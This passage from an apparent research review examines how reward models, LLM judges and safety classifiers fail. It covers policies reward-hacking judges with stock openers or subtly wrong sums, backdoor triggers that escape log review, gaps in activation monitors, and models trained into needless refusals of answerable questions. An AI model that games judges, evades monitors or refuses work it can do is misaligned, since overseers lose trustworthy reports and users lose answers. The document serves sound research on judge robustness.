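This is encouraging for a monitor that detects harmfulness directly from a chat model's activations. *HARC* uses the same distinction in training, linking the two directions so that activity along either one leads to a refusal. It was more robust than six other defences across four attacks.

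The results may not extend to separate safety classifiers, which have no refusal step between recognising harm and giving a verdict. A suffix that changes a classifier's label from "unsafe" to "safe" must move the last activation across the decision boundary. An earlier layer could still represent the request correctly, but experiments on chat models don't show whether one does.

### Where translations meet and ciphers don't

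Translations are the clearest case of texts that start far apart and come together inside a model. Verma and colleagues measured this in the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by comparing matching and unrelated sentences, using cosine similarity between activations averaged over all tokens. The score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through, and was much higher than the score for ciphers.

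OmniGuard takes its input from that layer. It is a small network with two hidden layers, so it can draw curved boundaries that a linear probe can't. To check the choice of layer, Verma and colleagues trained versions on other layers and compared their average accuracy on four sets of toxic and harmless texts:

| Layer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% |
| 57 | 73% |
| 75 | 68% |
| Last | Under 60% |

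The last layer gave the worst results, probably because a language model uses it to choose the next token, which depends on the language as well as the meaning. In a separate judge, training can adapt the last layer to producing a verdict, so its layers may rank differently.

A classifier on a chat model's activations is also very fast, because the chat model has to compute those activations anyway. OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds on a test that took the fastest separate classifier 4.85 seconds. It also learned new disguises quickly. On requests hidden in the structure of a short computer program, its accuracy rose from close to 50% to almost 100% with fewer than five labelled examples. The activations must already have contained the relevant difference, so the classifier only had to move its boundary.

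A model can't make such a quick correction if it hasn't recovered the meaning, as happens with codes that were rare in its pretraining text. Output that reports a successful decoding is not reliable evidence that the model decoded the message. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes open models whose output reported a successful decoding and then answered an unrelated request. For example, Mistral 7B responded to an encoded request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce.

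The image version of OmniGuard can fail suddenly. It uses activations from Molmo-7B, a model that processes text and images. Its accuracy was at least 98.8% on harmful requests in four kinds of disguised picture, but 0.4% when the picture contained encoded text.

A missed translation can therefore be a sharp failure at one layer and less sharp at others. A missed cipher is a sharp failure only if the model can decode the cipher. Models can differ in this ability, so a judge's developer and the developer of the chat model it guards may reach different conclusions about whether the same failure is sharp.

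### The choice of measure inside the model

All these verdicts depend on how the tester measures distance. The bound at the start of this section uses straight-line distance. Suppose the model rescales its last activation so that the squares of its 4,096 numbers average 1, which gives it a length of 64. For two such activations 2.5 apart,

cosine distance = 2.5² / (2 · 64²) ≈ 0.0008.

Two texts can therefore differ by 5 in reward while their cosine distance is less than 0.001, and a tester using a fixed cut-off of 0.01 would call them almost identical.

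The two measures also gave different results in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments. Cosine distance gave the activating prompts a higher z-score in all eight backdoored models, but in five of them straight-line distance was better at ranking the relevant groups of prompts near the top.

A network's behaviour doesn't even determine which pairs of texts are close. In the earlier menu example, the last activation is (3.0, 1.0) for "free of nuts" and (3.0, 2.5) for "not free of nuts", a distance of 1.5. Only the first number affects the reward, because w is (1, 0). A third line with the activation (5.0, 1.0) would be 2 away from "free of nuts", so the negated line would be nearer. Multiplying the second number by 10 for every text would leave all the rewards the same, but the negated line would then be 15 away and the third line, still 2 away, would be nearer. The same rescaling at an earlier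 layer would also leave the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights were adjusted to compensate.

One remedy is to measure each direction relative to how much it usually varies. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

d = √((h − h′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − h′)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations over a sample of ordinary texts. If someone stretches one direction by 10, S changes with it and d stays the same. The result still depends on the sample, so a tester should draw it from the texts that the judge normally receives.

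### What a monitor of activations can miss

A monitor needs access to the weights, or at least the activations, so a customer who can only send texts to a judge through an online service can't use one. The token position also matters. Haselhorst and colleagues score the final token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and note that this could miss a behaviour that begins only during the answer. This is less of a problem for a reward model, which gives its score as soon as it has read the text, than for a classifier that writes out its reasoning first.

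A monitor trained on labelled activations is another learned judge, so it can make over-sharp and over-smooth errors of its own. It also misses whatever the model misses. Anyone who controls the model's training can train its activations to look normal, but when Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a single backdoor, the backdoor then worked less than half the time.

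## What training against a judge finds, and what deployed judges show

Researchers planted, searched for or wrote nearly all the failures described so far. In ordinary use, a reward model's errors can surface during reinforcement learning, when developers use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy may drift towards it, which is known as reward hacking.

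### How a policy comes across an error

A policy learns only from answers it has actually written, so an error that it never stumbles on has no effect on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They define the exposure of a flaw as

exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that show the flaw, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. An exact three-token trigger may pass every time, but its exposure is practically zero, because random writing would take over a trillion texts to hit it.

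The researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using seven language models as judges, and checked its answers for 14 known flaws, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers were flawed in these ways. At that rate, a judge that accepted every flawed answer would give about eight undeserved rewards in a 300-step run, and the control runs showed no exploitation. The researchers therefore raised the rate of flawed answers, p, by mixing known amounts of them into the policy's earlier training.

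The policy then began exploiting the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the flaw the policy wrote most often in only two. The policy was rewarded for a flaw between 234 and 804 times before that flaw took over.

Difficulty matters as well. The training method compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of

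√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is 1.87 when q is 0.2 and 0.70 when q is 0.64. An accepted cheat therefore pulls the policy almost three times as strongly on hard problems, where few honest answers pass, as on easier ones. All the exploitation happened on hard problems.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. It exploited the model that judge was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs, because that model accepted the flawed answers less often.

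By this reasoning, a policy should rarely exploit an exact trigger phrase or a searched suffix. Under-trained tokens are also hard to reach, since a policy with the same vocabulary seldom writes them, and a policy that answers in plain English is unlikely to produce a cipher. A backdoor that responds to a topic is much easier to reach, because the training prompts can bring up the topic. Over-smooth errors may be the easiest to reach, since every policy makes ordinary mistakes and a judge that fails to detect them rewards them from the first training step.

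### Generic openers that pass as answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a judge failure found by accident. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, the judge classified the response as matching the reference or not. In one failed run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

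The team then tested ten such responses, some of them phrases and some just punctuation or a blank space, on a range of judges. None of the ten answers any question, so every acceptance is an error. These are the error rates on one set of general questions:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
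| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped, but asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists in at least one newer model. Lyu and colleagues tested two open Qwen models from 2026 with 14 similar responses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 85% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 responses at most 1.5% of the time.

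A response that fools a judge in this way can be a single token. Replacing it with a wrong number, which most judges would reject, takes one edit, so the failure is sharp under edit distance. The failure is also extremely wide, because the same response works on thousands of unrelated questions and several different responses work on the same judge. Such short, widely effective responses are easy for a policy to find.

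To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added the fragments, which included none of the ten test responses, to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two new judges on the mixture, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the general questions, both judges had error rates of 0.2% or less. On a harder set, a judge trained without the fragments accepted one phrase 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the new 7-billion-parameter judge and 2.8% for the larger one. But the larger judge accepted one punctuation mark 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the judge trained without the fragments. The smaller judge's agreement with people was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

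### Fluent answers with a wrong sum

The errors that Wang (2026) recorded in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* are much harder to notice than openers, which are obvious once somebody reads the policy's output. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems. The judges stayed fixed during training and had no reference answers, so they could only assess whether a solution looked right.

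With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, none improved average test accuracy by more than 4 points at any check. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one had no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

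One accepted solution is correct until the end, where it gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. The total appears twice, so correcting it to 41 takes two character edits, which change the true label from wrong to right. A judge that accepts both versions is over-smooth in the same way as one that misses a "not". The policy doesn't need to find a particular string to benefit, since any plausible-looking solution with a small error somewhere will do.

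Wang reports checking for odd tokens or stock phrases in only one combination, with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, and the policy had not turned to them. The wrong answers that passed were about as long as the other answers. Larger judges from the same family accepted a smaller share of wrong answers. Even so, late in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%.

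### A policy trained to find errors

A developer can also look for reachable errors on purpose. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), presents Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find them. The policy earns a high reward when the target reward model scores its answer above the usual level and a second reward model scores it very low. Adv-RM uses the second model because an answer that both models score highly is probably good.

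To measure success, four people compared each answer with an ordinary one without knowing which was which. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the new answer and the people preferred the ordinary one. The researchers also tested a policy that had simply trained against the target for three times as long as was useful, and a method that swaps words for synonyms:

| Target | Adv-RM | Over-long ordinary training | Synonym swaps |
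| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The third column is the best guide to what happens when nobody is looking for errors. It may still overstate the danger, because a target and a person can easily disagree about two answers of similar quality. In a simulated version of the test, the researchers counted only answers in the bottom 5% for quality. By that measure, over-long training succeeded on 1.3% of new prompts and Adv-RM on all of them. The over-trained policies mostly wrote decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

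Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, although both came from the same company. These weaknesses cover broad classes of text, and a policy found them through trial and error, so none of them depends on one exact string.

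The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with a good ordinary answer marked as better than an Adv-RM answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the method no longer found any adversarial answers. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, probably because the Adv-RM answers are too similar. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

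Adv-RM misses any error that both reward models share. Disagreement between the two models is also of limited use as a general sign of low quality. Among Adv-RM's answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70, so the answers the models disagreed on most were usually bad. Among ordinary answers, it was −0.05. A developer who flags answers on which two judges disagree would catch strange answers like Adv-RM's but learn almost nothing about the quality of ordinary ones.

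### Good answers that score too low

Reinforcement learning finds only the errors where a judge scores an answer too high. If the judge scores a good answer too low, the policy writes fewer answers like it, and the error stops showing up. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for both kinds of error with a method called REFORM.

The search for good answers with low scores started with a language model that writes good answers and used the reward model to steer its choice among likely words towards low scores. The search for bad answers with high scores started with a model trained to write bad answers and steered it towards high scores. Another language model, Gemini, assessed whether the results were still good or bad as intended. Random edits and prompts about known weaknesses also turned up overrated bad answers but were poor at finding underrated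 good ones.

The researchers generated variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the variants it ranked wrongly to the training data, with the ranking corrected, and retrained the model. They then tested it by padding answers, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words and putting harmful words in capitals. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy under these changes than the original, though it did slightly worse with capitals.

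Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Gemini rated answers from policies trained with the new model as harmful no more often than before, and perhaps slightly less often. REFORM used a single 7-billion-parameter model throughout, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it finds every failure.

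### What a trained model inherits from its judge

Underrating answers can do severe damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 runs to train two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

A lenient judge accepts so many wrong answers that the model never learns to abstain, so the researchers also tried stricter cut-offs. At the strictest cut-off, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted only answers to which it gave a more than 98% probability of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

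The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had previously named correctly, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name, so it could still produce most of the answers.

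To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 on former capitals by hand:

| Of the 12 correct answers, rejected | Former capitals Llama then refused | Former capitals Qwen then refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The first row shows that strict grading does some harm even without an error about this category. With a more lenient set of verdicts, Llama's refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all 12 to 90% when it rejected them all.

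A model trained against a judge can treat two kinds of question more differently than the judge does. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former capitals and 46% of those about present-day capitals. The model trained against it refused 89% of questions about former capitals and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Errors about single answers did not carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambling function of the question and answer fell within a fixed 35% of its range. The trained models' wrong answers passed this grader 83% to 85% of the time on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, which is the rate expected by chance. This kind of error is nearly as sensitive as possible, because changing any word gives a new, effectively random verdict. The variance at each position is therefore 4 · 0.35 ·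 0.65, or 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The models could memorise the accepted answers one by one, but those answers had no shared pattern to generalise. The model did learn the doubt about former capitals, which covers a whole region of similar questions.

Adding judges didn't help. A majority vote of five rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. A far simpler grader worked better. The researchers asked the untrained model each question 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct if it came up at least 20 times. Models trained this way scored almost the same as models trained with the real answers, and refused only 9% to 11% of the former-capital questions they could answer. The cut-off of 20 was too low for one model on one dataset, where the model often gave the same wrong answer 20 times or more.

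The experiments cover short factual questions. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' errors on it did not cluster by category, so it remains unclear whether safety judges pass on their blind spots.

### What errors in use can reveal

A developer's incident report, or the system card published with a new model, can include only the errors someone noticed. The collapse Zhao and colleagues investigated was easy to notice because the responses became very short. Wang's policies produced answers of normal length, and only a comparison with the correct results revealed the errors. The lost capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments barely affected the usual statistics, because models trained with equally strict random rejections lost about as many known answers overall, spread over other subjects.

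Records of errors over-represent conspicuous, common failures. Suppose reviewers check a random 100,000 of a safety classifier's verdicts and find no error of a certain kind. They can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 3 in 100,000 texts. That bound is useful for a failure such as a missed negation, because ordinary users write negations all the time, but it is no evidence against a planted trigger that they never type. A backdoored classifier can produce the same logs as a clean one for years, until the attacker sends the trigger. Even then, the log gains only one more "safe" verdict, and the error is visible only to someone who reads the message.

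### Whether fresh feedback repairs the judge

People disagree about how much exploitable judges matter. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that such judges undermine most plans for keeping advanced AI under control, because those plans typically rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. When the helper supplies the reward, training encourages the main system to exploit it.

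FAR.AI doesn't expect the weakness to disappear as systems improve. Its main example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers used less than 14% of KataGo's computation to train an opponent that beat it in 97% of games by exploiting its mistakes. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving such weaknesses before AI transforms society. It was most hopeful about training methods that tolerate a flawed helper model.

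The usual reply is that ordinary training already tolerates a reward model that isn't robust. If a policy exploits the reward model, people rate some of the strange answers it produces, and the next version of the reward model is trained on those ratings and stops rewarding such answers. The reward model needs to be right only about the answers the policy currently writes, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human ratings.

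FAR.AI accepts that fresh feedback helps but doubts that it arrives in time. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a flaw took over after 234 to 804 undeserved rewards. By then, people checking one answer in a hundred would have seen between two and eight of the answers that earned those rewards. Whether that is enough depends on how much a reward model learns from each correction, which in turn depends on how wide its failures are.

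The optimistic view assumes that failures are wide and fairly few, so correcting a handful of examples removes a whole class. Adv-RM supports this, since two rounds of 1,000 examples each were enough to stop one persistent method of attack. Judges that learned from sentence fragments to reject phrases they had not seen also support it. The pessimistic view assumes that there are many separate failures, that each needs its own corrections, and that another is always easy to find. Lyu and colleagues have some evidence for this. In two runs they blocked the flaw the policy had exploited before, and it exploited a different one after only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. However, they had planted all 14 flaws in advance, which made the next one unusually easy to find.

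People also disagree about how much harm is done when a policy briefly exploits a reward model before developers fix it. Some see this as wasted computation, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix. Others worry that rewarding bad behaviour even for a short time could teach the policy habits that later corrections only hide. One proposal avoids this but requires more ratings. Developers let the policy train for a while, have people rate the results, retrain the reward model, and then return the policy to its earlier state before continuing. The final policy would never have received the mistaken rewards that the raters caught.

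Feedback on the policy's outputs works less well for answers that the judge underrates, because the policy stops giving them. Once Llama has learned to reply "I don't know" about the Roman Empire, raters no longer see "Rome" and can't mark it as correct. They would have to write the answer themselves or collect it from Llama as it was before this training.

The argument about feedback also depends on the policy writing the text. But a safety classifier judges messages from users, and a user who has learned a trigger can send it on the first try.
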